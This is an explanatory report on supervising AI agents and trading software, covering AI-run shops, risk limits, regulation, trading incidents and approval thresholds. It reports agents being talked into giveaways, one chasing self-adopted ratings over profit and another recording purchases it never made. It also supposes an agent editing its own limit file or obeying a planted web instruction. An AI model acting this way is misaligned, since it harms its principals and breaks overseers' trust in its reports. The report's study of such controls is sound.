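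New tools supported this procedure by letting Claude always see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers and collect payment before placing an order. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Anthropic also created a separate agent to design and order custom merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic credits part of that success to the clear division of work, which let the original agent concentrate on food and drink.

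Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic set up another AI agent as chief executive to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and on these the business lost the whole price of an item, where it might have lost only part of it on a discount. The chief executive turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses because it ran on the same model. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite the chief executive.

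These results can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions over the same months, while its employees were getting tired of haggling. The agents also still judged unfamiliar proposals poorly. Both were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was saying he didn't think humans could run the vending machine much better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports this without any accounts to support it, and Petersson's company has an obvious interest in the claim. Petersson also acknowledged that the agents do best with simple operations. Before a Fortune conference, about 25 journalists tested another Andon Labs agent by asking it to obtain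 supplies. It rejected a forged letter of authorisation, but dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then ordered everything the night before the event.

### How objectives go wrong

Principals often replace what they want with something they can measure. For example, brokers commonly judge an execution algorithm against the average price of all the day's trades in a share, weighted by volume. Suppose a share starts the day at 50 dollars, and a program's own sales make up 60 percent of the day's volume, at an average of 49 dollars. Everybody else sells at an average of 49.50. The program's own sales pull the day's average down to 49.20, so it appears to have lost only 20 cents a share, although its principal received a dollar less than the starting price.

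An agent may even adopt a measure that its principal never chose. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a vending agent that rated customers for "trust" and "business" in every message because a customer had asked it to. During a "happy hour", it offered 50 dollars of store credit for 1 dollar. When another customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent agreed to give him 50,000 dollars of credit for 1,000 dollars and rated him ten out of ten on both scales. Andon Labs concluded that the agent prioritized the scores far above profit. When an agent pursues a proxy, the proxy can improve while the principal's position gets worse, and a more capable agent may widen the gap. The principal needs a second measure that the agent can't easily influence, such as the price before the order began or the cash in the bank.

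Mistakes are more scattered when the instruction is vague, because the model fills each gap with a guess. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Almost everything else was left to Luna, and Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as letting it "do whatever it wanted". The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the shop had a great many candles and no price tags.

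By September, Luna had 60,000 dollars left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). New shops often lose money at first, so the loss alone doesn't prove the agent chose badly. An agent running a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm made a clearer mistake when it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, as Willison (2026) relates in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

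Some instructions are so open that almost no result could count as a failure. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment with a marketplace for AI agents, one person told Claude to buy itself a gift for less than 5 dollars, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. The price cap was the only part of the instruction it could have broken. A principal can reduce this problem by stating which results she would consider bad, or by having the agent ask before it acts.

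The discounts in Anthropic's office had a different cause. Claude kept giving way to whoever was asking, even though it had a clear objective and could explain why the discounts harmed it. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too accommodating, and Andon Labs saw agents give discounts after being explicitly told not to. These errors nearly always favour the customer, unlike those caused by a vague instruction, and they become more costly as customers learn what works. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shopkeeper, they talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

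Rewriting the objective does little to help an agent that already understands it. Andon Labs found that reminding its agents about profit helped, but someone had to notice the problem first. Collecting payment before ordering an item is more dependable because it protects the shop even when a customer wins an argument with the agent.

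## Limits on price, size, position and loss

Separate software checks each order against numerical limits set in advance and blocks any order that breaks them. Because these checks do not depend on the agent's judgement, they can protect the principal even after the agent has misread its instructions or been swayed by a stranger. Each limit catches only certain mistakes, so an order usually has to pass several.

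### One order through seven checks

Suppose the investor with the 10,000-dollar account turns her 500-dollar approval threshold into a hard cap on every order and adds other limits. Her agent holds 32 shares of ROAR, the stock in Robinhood's sample instruction. The last trade was at 48.90 dollars. The agent sends a limit order for ten more shares at 49 dollars each, so the purchase can cost at most 490 dollars.

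| Check | Her limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted instrument | Shares and funds listed in the United States | ROAR qualifies |
| Price band | Within 5 percent of the last trade | 49 dollars is 0.2 percent above it |
| Order size | 500 dollars | 490 dollars |
| Order rate | Five orders a minute | The second order this minute |
| Resulting position | 2,000 dollars in one company | Blocked, because 1,565 dollars held plus 490 makes 2,055 |
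| Available capital | Cash not committed to other orders | Eight shares cost at most 392 dollars, and 800 are free |
| Daily loss | 10 percent below the previous close | The account is down 1.2 percent |

The order for ten shares fails the position check. The agent tries again with eight, which would bring the holding to 1,957 dollars, and this order passes all seven checks. It would leave 408 dollars of uncommitted cash, below the 500 at which the investor gets a warning. Because that is a soft limit, she can dismiss the warning, and when she does, the order goes to the market.

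The checks on instrument, price and size need only the order and a current price. The other checks need a record of what the agent has already done, including orders that are still open. If the agent sent two orders to buy eight shares each in the same second, and the software counted only completed trades, each order would appear to bring the holding to 1,957 dollars, although together they would bring it to 2,349 dollars.

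The loss limit should block purchases but allow sales. If it blocked every order once the account had fallen 10 percent, the agent could not sell the shares that were falling.

### What these limits still allow

An agent can invest a whole 10,000-dollar account in 20 orders of 500 dollars, then sell everything with 20 more. All 40 orders are within the 500-dollar cap, and at five a minute they take eight minutes. The day's turnover is then 20,000 dollars, twice the value of the account.

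If each trade loses 0.1 percent of its value to the gap between buying and selling prices, that day's trading costs 20 dollars. An agent that did the same on all of the roughly 250 trading days in a year would lose about 39 percent of the account, even if share prices never moved. A cap on the day's total purchases, say 1,000 dollars, would prevent this. If an agent took "every time" as permission to buy 100 dollars of ROAR every five minutes, the cap would also stop it after ten orders instead of 78.

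The 10 percent loss limit has a different weakness, which is that an investor can lose more than 10 percent even with a stop, an automatic instruction to sell once the loss reaches the limit. Investors often assume that a stop caps their loss, but it can sell only at a price that somebody is offering. Suppose an account is fully invested and worth 10,000 dollars at the close, and bad news overnight makes its shares open 15 percent lower. The account drops straight to 8,500 dollars without ever being worth 9,000, so the stop sells at about 8,500 and the investor loses about 1,500 dollars instead of 1,000. A market-wide trading halt would not help her, since it would prevent her from selling too.

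To lose no more than 1,000 dollars in a 15 percent overnight fall, she could hold at most 1,000 / 0.15, or about 6,667 dollars, in shares overnight and would have to keep the rest in cash.

### Value at risk and drawdown

A limit in dollars treats all shares alike, although 5,000 dollars in a small mining company can lose far more in a day than 5,000 dollars in a broad fund. Firms therefore also limit estimated losses. The usual measure is *value at risk* (VaR), a loss that the portfolio should exceed only rarely. If *L* is the loss over a day and *c* is the chosen confidence level,

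VaR(*c*) = the smallest *v* for which P(*L* > *v*) ≤ 1 − *c*.

If daily returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average close to zero, this becomes

VaR(*c*) = *zσV*,

where *V* is the value of the portfolio, *σ* is the standard deviation of its daily return, and *z* is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence or 2.326 for 99 percent.

Suppose the investor's 10,000 dollars are all in shares whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.2 percent. Her 95 percent VaR is 1.645 × 0.012 × 10,000, or 197 dollars. She should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. With a VaR limit of 200 dollars, the agent could stay fully invested. If the standard deviation doubled to 2.4 percent, VaR would rise to 395 dollars and the agent would have to move about half the account into cash.

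Since *σ* comes from past prices, a calm period allows large positions, and the limit tightens only after prices have begun to swing. VaR also doesn't measure how bad the worst days are. For example, a position might gain 50 dollars on 97 days in 100 and lose 1,500 dollars on the other three. It would make 3.50 dollars a day on average, and its 95 percent VaR would show no loss because it loses money on fewer than 5 percent of days. An agent that maximised expected profit under a VaR limit would make this position as large as its other limits allowed. *Expected shortfall*, the average loss over the worst 5 percent of days, reflects these large losses and is 880 dollars here.

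*Drawdown* measures losses that have already happened. It is the fall from the highest value the account has reached:

*D*(*t*) = (*M*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)) / *M*(*t*),

where *V*(*t*) is the value at time *t* and *M*(*t*) is the highest value up to then. The maximum drawdown is the largest *D* over a period. If the account grows to 12,000 dollars and then slips to 10,200, its drawdown is 15 percent, although the investor still has 200 dollars more than she put in.

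A drawdown limit catches slow losses that a daily limit misses. An agent that lost 2 percent a day for ten days would never reach a 10 percent daily limit, but the account would be down 18 percent. It would have crossed a 10 percent drawdown limit on the sixth day. The calculation has to leave out deposits and withdrawals, or a 1,000-dollar deposit would look like a recovery.

### Who can change a limit

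Hard and soft limits work best together. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) recommends setting soft limits at lower thresholds, so that traders get a warning before an order reaches the hard limit. It also recommends that overriding a warning should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. ESMA does not accept a block as hard if the trading desk can lift it, and says traders should not be able to get round one by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

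Soft limits need more care when the trader is an AI agent. If the warning goes only to the agent and the agent can override it, no person has reconsidered the order. Either the warning has to reach a person or the limit should be hard.

A hard limit works only if the agent can't change it. Suppose the investor's agent runs on her laptop and reads its 500-dollar cap from a settings file that it can also edit. The agent might raise the cap to get the return she asked for, or to follow an instruction planted on a web page. A cap written into the agent's instructions is no stronger. A cap on the broker's server would hold in all these cases, as long as the agent's connection lets it place orders but not change settings.

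*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, describes a similar separation for agents in general. People set the constraints and budgets, and permission gates control the agent's use of its tools. ESMA already applies the principle to brokers that give clients direct access to exchanges. The broker must run its own checks, separate from the client's, and only the broker may set or change them.

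A kill switch is for failures that nobody anticipated when setting the limits. It has to cancel every open order at every exchange, and somebody has to know when to use it. Using it halfway through a job can also expose the principal to losses. If a bank has promised a client the return on a set of shares and stops its software after buying only half of them, the bank bears the risk on the other half until somebody finishes the purchase.

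### What American and European rules require

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes brokers responsible for risk controls. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

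The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the rule's requirements. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also block erroneous orders, meaning orders that exceed set limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

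The broker chooses the thresholds, which mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent that spends its principal's own $10,000 on bad shares in ordinary-sized orders may lose most of the money without breaching any threshold.

The European Union's rules for firms that trade by algorithm are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires price collars, a maximum value and a maximum volume for each order, and a cap on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. The firm must count each order towards its limits immediately after sending it. It must also have a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member turns the system back on.

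RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, and its monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm may release an order that its checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it.

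ESMA's 2026 briefing, which is not binding, lists the same pre-trade checks. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if software chose the price, quantity or timing, so the rules apply even when a person approves each order. It also considers it good practice for a firm to think about retesting after it changes a threshold or retrains a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested one.

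### Knight Capital, August 2012

In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. It had position limits but had not connected them to the software that sent its orders. An SEC order describes what followed, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

The fault lay in a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg broke large orders into small ones, and a counter made it stop once the large order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to handle small investors' orders under a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and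 nobody checked the installation.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending small orders after the large ones had filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short (sold without owning) about 3.15 billion dollars of shares in 74 others. It lost more than 460 million dollars.

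Knight's unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit. If they had grown at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in less than a second, but the limit could not block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, which showed trades only after they had happened and did not display the limits. Knight also had a price check, but it did not apply to orders that had arrived before the market opened, as these had. Knight did not compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it, a check that would have addressed the fault directly.

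Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its staff looked for the problem while the software kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule.

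### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London trading arm had hard limits that could block orders, but none covered the total value of a basket of shares. On 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reports that this created orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks. Because a data feed was down, the figure the trader checked was calculated at minus 1 per unit, so it showed the minus 58 million the trader expected.

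The system put 711 warnings into one pop-up box, which showed 18 lines at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises Britain's largest financial firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, each above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. One of them applied to the basket's total value but could not display the amount without market data. A final box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

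Orders worth 189 billion dollars then reached an execution algorithm, which limited the damage by spreading the sales over the rest of the day. Other controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders after they had begun trading. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares was just over 4 percent below its previous close. The monitoring teams did not alert the trader, who noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the whole order about 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup had sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares by then, and it lost 48 million dollars. The two regulators fined the firm about 61.6 million pounds in total.

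The hard limit of 2 billion dollars an order had the same weakness as the investor's 500-dollar cap, because it didn't limit the total. Across 349 orders, it could have let through up to 698 billion dollars. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, and the FCA found that a similar limit in London would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added one there within two weeks, set at 4 billion dollars, and cut the limit on each order to 250 million dollars.

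The new hard limit of four billion dollars is still almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. If a trader typed one zero too many and created a basket of 580 million dollars instead of 58 million, it would be under the hard limit and only soft limits could catch it. A much lower hard limit would block legitimate trades, so a firm has to decide how large a mistake it can afford.

Thresholds can also become outdated. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5 percent since the order arrived. The firm raised the threshold to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. A 5 percent threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

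### The 250,000-dollar tip

On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on the social network X and sent its entire holding of a crypto token instead. The developer, who worked at OpenAI, had given the agent 50,000 dollars and told it to "make no mistakes". Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives the loss as about 250,000 dollars, by the agent's own account.

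A stranger asked an AI agent for about $320 worth of cryptocurrency to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens to send, checked its balance only after the purchase, and then sent all 52 million tokens it held. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's developer, pashpashpash, explains that a restart had wiped the agent's memory of an earlier gift of 5 percent of the token's total supply.

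The size of the loss depends on when and how one values the tokens. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* values them at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and more than $420,000 later. The recipient got only about $40,000 for them because there were too few buyers, and the agent's owner might not have got much more by selling them.

A hard cap on the value of each transfer, such as 500 dollars, would have blocked the mistaken transfer while allowing the intended tip. The wallet would have had to enforce the cap, because the agent was working from the wrong amount and its own check could have approved the transfer. An order-rate limit would not have caught a single transfer, and a daily loss limit would have triggered only after the tokens were gone.

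However, a dollar cap requires a reliable price, which a new token may not have. Citigroup's warning about the whole basket had failed to show an amount for the same reason. A wallet should refuse any transfer it cannot value, or cap the share of the balance that can leave at once. With a 1 percent cap, the same mistake would have cost at most about 2,500 dollars.

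## Which decisions still need a person's approval

Hard limits stop orders that nobody should place. Most orders pass these limits, and the principal has to decide which of them to check before they go ahead. Financial firms rarely give up checking altogether. Sisodia cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 55 percent of firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making but only 2 percent were fully autonomous.

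### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the owner of a small firm has an agent that proposes to buy 20,000 dollars of shares. She believes that 1 percent of its orders contain a mistake, and that a mistake loses 5 percent of the order's value on average. If she lets the order through unchecked, her expected loss from mistakes is 1 percent of 5 percent of 20,000 dollars, or 10 dollars. She catches about 80 percent of the mistakes in the orders she checks, so a check saves her 8 dollars on average. The check takes six minutes, which costs 5 dollars if her time is worth 50 dollars an hour, so she should check the order.

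The same reasoning gives a rule for orders of any size. Review is worth its cost *c* when

*r* × *q* × *l* × *V* > *c*,

where *V* is the value of the order, *q* is the chance that it contains an error, *l* is the share of its value that an error loses, and *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error. Dividing both sides by *rql* gives the approval threshold:

*T* = *c* / (*rql*).

With her figures, the threshold is 5 / (0.8 × 0.01 × 0.05), or 12,500 dollars, and smaller orders should go through unchecked. If she lowers her estimate of *q* to 0.5 percent, the threshold doubles to 25,000 dollars, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before, so setting a reliable threshold requires good evidence about the agent's errors.

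The other figures matter just as much.

| Case | *c* | *r* | *q* | *l* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check | $5 | 80% | 1% | 5% | $12,500 |
| Careful check, fewer errors expected | $5 | 80% | 0.5% | 5% | $25,000 |
| Fifteen-second glance | $0.20 | 20% | 1% | 5% | $2,000 |
| Careful check of a payment nobody can reverse | $5 | 80% | 1% | 100% | $625 |

A glance takes less time than a careful check but catches fewer mistakes. If a reviewer expects 1 percent of ordinary orders to be wrong, she does best to ignore those below 2,000 dollars, glance at those between 2,000 and 16,000, and check larger ones carefully, because catching the extra mistakes is then worth more than the extra time.

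By this standard, the investor with the 10,000-dollar account seems to have set her initial approval threshold too low, at 500 dollars. A glance at a 500-dollar order would cost her 20 cents and save her 5 cents on average, so it would be worthwhile only if she thought at least one order in 25 was wrong. She might reasonably think so during an agent's first week. Approving a few orders would also show her how the agent behaves, a benefit the formula leaves out.

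### Mistakes that a size threshold misses

Some mistakes cost a larger share of an order than others, so a principal can set a separate threshold for each kind of action instead of a single one for all. An investor can easily resell an index fund she bought by mistake, but a mistaken crypto payment can lose the whole amount, which is why the threshold in the last row of the table is so low.

Even separate thresholds account only for average losses. The formula treats a 1 percent chance of losing 100,000 dollars as no worse than a certain loss of 1,000 dollars, but a firm that could not survive losing 100,000 dollars should pay more to avoid that risk. It may want a person to approve such an order even when the average saving is less than the cost of the reviewer's time.

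An approval threshold for single orders can miss large losses from errors that occur together. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders of 1,000 dollars each in a day, all far below the 12,500-dollar threshold. If mistakes occur independently, about ten orders go wrong that day and the firm loses about 500 dollars. If the mistakes all come from one source, such as a faulty price feed, no orders go wrong on 99 days in 100, but on the other day every order is wrong and the firm loses 50,000 dollars.

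The average loss is 500 dollars a day in both cases, so the formula gives the same threshold. But when the mistakes share a source, one check of the day's list may catch them all. The list is worth a million dollars, so a 5-dollar check with an 80 percent chance of catching the fault saves 400 dollars on average. Knight Capital's runaway program also sent small orders, and a person who approved only large ones could have missed them while the total grew into the billions.

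An agent can avoid review under a threshold like the investor's 500-dollar one by splitting a large purchase into small orders, which execution algorithms do routinely. A principal can close this gap by applying the threshold to the whole purchase before it is split, and to the day's total in each security.

### Small bond orders that trade untouched

Traders of corporate bonds (tradable company debt) apply similar rules to much larger sums. A fund buying a bond commonly asks several dealers for quotes and picks the best. Doing this by hand takes about as long for $50,000 of bonds as for $5 million, so small orders take up a lot of a trader's time relative to their value.

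Tradeweb and MarketAxess, which run electronic bond markets, both sell tools that execute trades automatically. Markets Media describes how clients of Tradeweb's tool, Automated Intelligent Execution (AiEX), set the conditions for a trade in advance, after which the tool routes and times their orders based on market conditions. In Risk.net's *OTC trading platform innovation of the year*, Tradeweb's Charlie Campbell-Johnston said the company built AiEX for bonds to free up traders' time by automating "low-touch business", or orders that need little attention. MarketAxess's equivalent is Auto-X, and WatersTechnology's *For MarketAxess, portfolio trading buoys flat revenue in Q3* lists a newer version, Adaptive Auto-X, among the products the company was betting on.

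A desk's rules might let the tool buy up to 500,000 dollars of a highly rated bond if at least three dealers reply and the lowest offer is no more than 0.1 percent above a reference price. Suppose the reference price is 98.50 and a trader wants 400,000 dollars' worth. If four dealers reply and the lowest offer is 98.56, about 0.06 percent above the reference, the order executes automatically. If only two dealers reply, or the lowest offer is 98.75, the order goes to the trader.

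These conditions help explain how a desk can leave such large orders unattended. If the price check limits the loss from a bad trade to about 0.1 percent of the trade's value, and the other figures stay as they were for the careful check, the approval threshold rises from 12,500 dollars to 625,000. The desk still needs the size limit to catch wrong quantities, because an order for ten times too many bonds would pass the price check if its price were competitive.

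Both companies report rapid growth in automated trading. In the third quarter of 2024, MarketAxess's automation tools handled 28 percent more volume and 37 percent more trades than a year earlier, and 49 percent more client firms used them, according to Markets Media. The average automated trade was therefore about 7 percent smaller, and the average firm using the tools automated about 8 percent fewer trades. New clients may have been starting with a few small orders.

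Tradeweb (2026) reports that AiEX handled a record proportion of European corporate-bond trades on its platform in April 2026, measured by both number and volume. Tradeweb reported another record for the tool in June. Exchange-traded fund volume through AiEX rose 306 percent over five years, with a 257 percent rise between 2024 and 2025. Those figures imply growth of only about 14 percent in the years up to 2024. The number of automated fund trades of more than 100,000 shares nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so clients were no longer using the tool only for small orders.

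These growth rates do not show what share of all bond trading happens without a person. Neither does a better-known figure on electronic trading. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) reports a Barclays analysis of trades of at least 5 million dollars in highly rated American bonds. By the end of 2025, about 35 percent went through electronic requests for quotes or through portfolio trades, which bundle many bonds together, up from 7 percent a little less than a decade earlier. That 35 percent can include trades in which a trader sent an electronic request and chose the winning quote herself.

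Outsiders may find the trend harder to follow because MarketAxess said it would stop publishing monthly statistics, according to The DESK's *MarketAxess loses grip on US credit e-trading* (2026). *Intercontinental Exchange to Acquire MarketAxess* (2026) had already announced, in July 2026, that the exchange operator ICE was buying the company.

### Rents that software sets and accepts

A bond trader who writes her own rules decides which trades go through without her review. In rental housing, the American government objected to how much the software's supplier and rival landlords influenced that kind of decision. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of rent-setting software for ordinary American apartment buildings. Its software recommends a rent for each floor plan, a group of similar apartments in one building. The landlord's staff can accept, reject or replace the recommendation.

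They can also turn on auto-accept, which puts a recommended rent into effect automatically if it meets certain conditions, such as a maximum increase or decrease. Suppose a one-bedroom floor plan rents for 1,800 dollars, and auto-accept allows changes of up to 2 percent a day and 4 percent a week. If the software recommends an increase of 1.5 percent every day, the first two take effect automatically and raise the rent to 1,854 dollars. The third would bring the week's increase to 4.6 percent, so it needs a person's approval. Without the weekly limit, five such increases would all take effect automatically and raise the rent to 1,939 dollars.

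The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. It alleged that the software used private data from competing landlords, including signed leases and occupancy, to recommend rents to each of them, and that RealPage designed it to align their prices. Several allegations concerned approval, the point at which a landlord accepts or rejects a recommended price.

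According to the U.S. Department of Justice, executives of two of the landlords, LivCor and Willow Bridge, took part in a user-group discussion that covered how often landlords accepted RealPage's recommendations. The department also alleged that Greystar gave Willow Bridge its standard auto-accept settings on request, including the daily and weekly limits and the days of the week it used the feature. Landlords with the same settings would accept the same increases automatically and have staff review the rest, and each would know roughly when the other's staff would step in.

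According to the complaint, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software's own rules also favoured rent increases. Competitors' rents determined a price floor and ceiling for each floor plan. The software did not recommend rents below the floor, but it could recommend rents above the ceiling. A landlord would have had to override the software to undercut the market, but might only have had to accept its recommendation to charge more than the market.

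RealPage and the U.S. Department of Justice filed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge had approved it by 19 May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which sets out the terms, allows RealPage to offer auto-accept only if each user has to set its conditions individually. It bars RealPage from prohibiting, discouraging or impeding overrides, and from rewarding landlords for accepting recommendations or its own staff for getting them to accept.

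The software must also let recommendations fall as far below the floor as they can rise above the ceiling. Any limit on how much a recommendation can change from one day to the next must be the same for increases and decreases, and the landlord chooses the percentage. RealPage generally may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate a landlord's recommendations. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and do not come from current leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years unless the department ends it early.

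RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty, according to ProPublica. The company described the software changes as "already made or planned", and its lawyer said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

The settlement makes it easier for landlords to decide for themselves, but it does not require anyone to review a rent. A landlord can set wide limits and accept nearly every recommendation automatically. The judgment requires users to set auto-accept's limits but does not expressly require them to be symmetrical, so a landlord could apparently accept every increase automatically and send every cut to a manager. Landlords may also use the software to record why staff rejected a recommendation. These records could show whether overrides work, but accepting is easier than rejecting if staff have to explain only rejections.

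### When managers overrule the software

The threshold formula counts the errors that a reviewer catches, but reviewers also replace good proposals with worse ones. Suppose the owner of the small firm replaces a good proposal with probability *f*, and this loses a share *m* of the order's value. Review is then worth its cost only when

[*rql* − (1 − *q*)*fm*]*V* > *c*.

If she wrongly replaces 2 percent of good orders and loses 1 percent of their value each time, the threshold for a careful check almost doubles, from $12,500 to about $24,800. If she wrongly replaces 5 percent, the expression in brackets becomes negative, and no order is large enough to justify her review because her losses from interfering grow with the size of the order.

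The best evidence on how often people override pricing software comes from Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Its software sets discounts by default, and category managers can override them to lower a price further. Overrides accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked overrides for randomly chosen groups of products and compared them with groups where overrides took effect. The managers did not know about the blocking in the first experiment.

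The first experiment covered only the worse half of overrides, as ranked by a forecast of the profit margin at the manager's price compared with the margin at the software's price. The second covered all overrides. The results below are for products whose prices managers had tried to change.

| Effect of blocking overrides | Worst-rated half | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the experiment | 32,897 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in eight countries |
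| Duration | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No statistically clear change |

The 237 percent gain is probably measured against a small base, because with the overrides in place, some products in that experiment would have made a profit and others a loss, partly cancelling out. There was still clearly a gain, partly because managers chose the same discount for every country, while the software could set a different one in each.

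The second experiment shows why Zalando should not abolish all overrides. Huelden and colleagues split the overrides by how well they were predicted to do, and found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise profit, but the estimate was too uncertain to be sure there was any effect. Managers knew about fashion trends that were hard to turn into data, and the predictions could help separate overrides based on such knowledge from the rest. Huelden and colleagues therefore suggest letting software block the overrides it expects to do badly, which reverses the usual rule that a person approves the software's decisions. Three of the four authors worked at Zalando, and two weeks is a short time to judge discounts that may be meant to clear stock by the end of a season.

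Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) found a similar split at a car-parts retailer, where the decision was whether to stop stocking a part in a store rather than how to price it. For each part, merchants could overrule the software only in randomly chosen stores. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Growing products have a short sales history, so the software has less data to learn from and a merchant's own knowledge is probably worth more.

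Managers may also overrule software because they are pursuing a different goal. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara, where software recommended the price cuts that would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Yet in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed its recommendations only 61.0 percent of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4 percent of the time in countries with franchises.

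When managers overrode the software, they mostly cut prices further than it advised. They had long judged a sale by how much stock was left at the end, although a shop can sometimes earn more by leaving a few items unsold than by cutting prices to clear them all. The more weeks of stock a product had left, the more likely they were to override the software. Managers also tended to merge price groups so they had fewer decisions to make. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra group of products to price made an override 2.6 percentage points more likely, while franchise managers became slightly less likely to override the software as the number of groups grew.

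Zara then changed managers' screens to show how much revenue they had earned relative to the value of their stock, but this made no clear difference to how often they accepted recommendations. A year later the company added the same figure from the previous year's sale for comparison, and franchise managers' acceptance rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara's own stores. Because Zara changed the screens in every country at once, this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. It also measures acceptance rather than profit, and managers can accept more recommendations without making better decisions.

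When a price change needs a manager's approval, failing to act can lose more money than a bad override. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) examined millions of price recommendations at nine hotels in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*. Prices at these hotels changed only when a manager acted. Managers changed the price of a given room and date about once a month, while the software updated its recommendation four times as often. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84 percent of the time.

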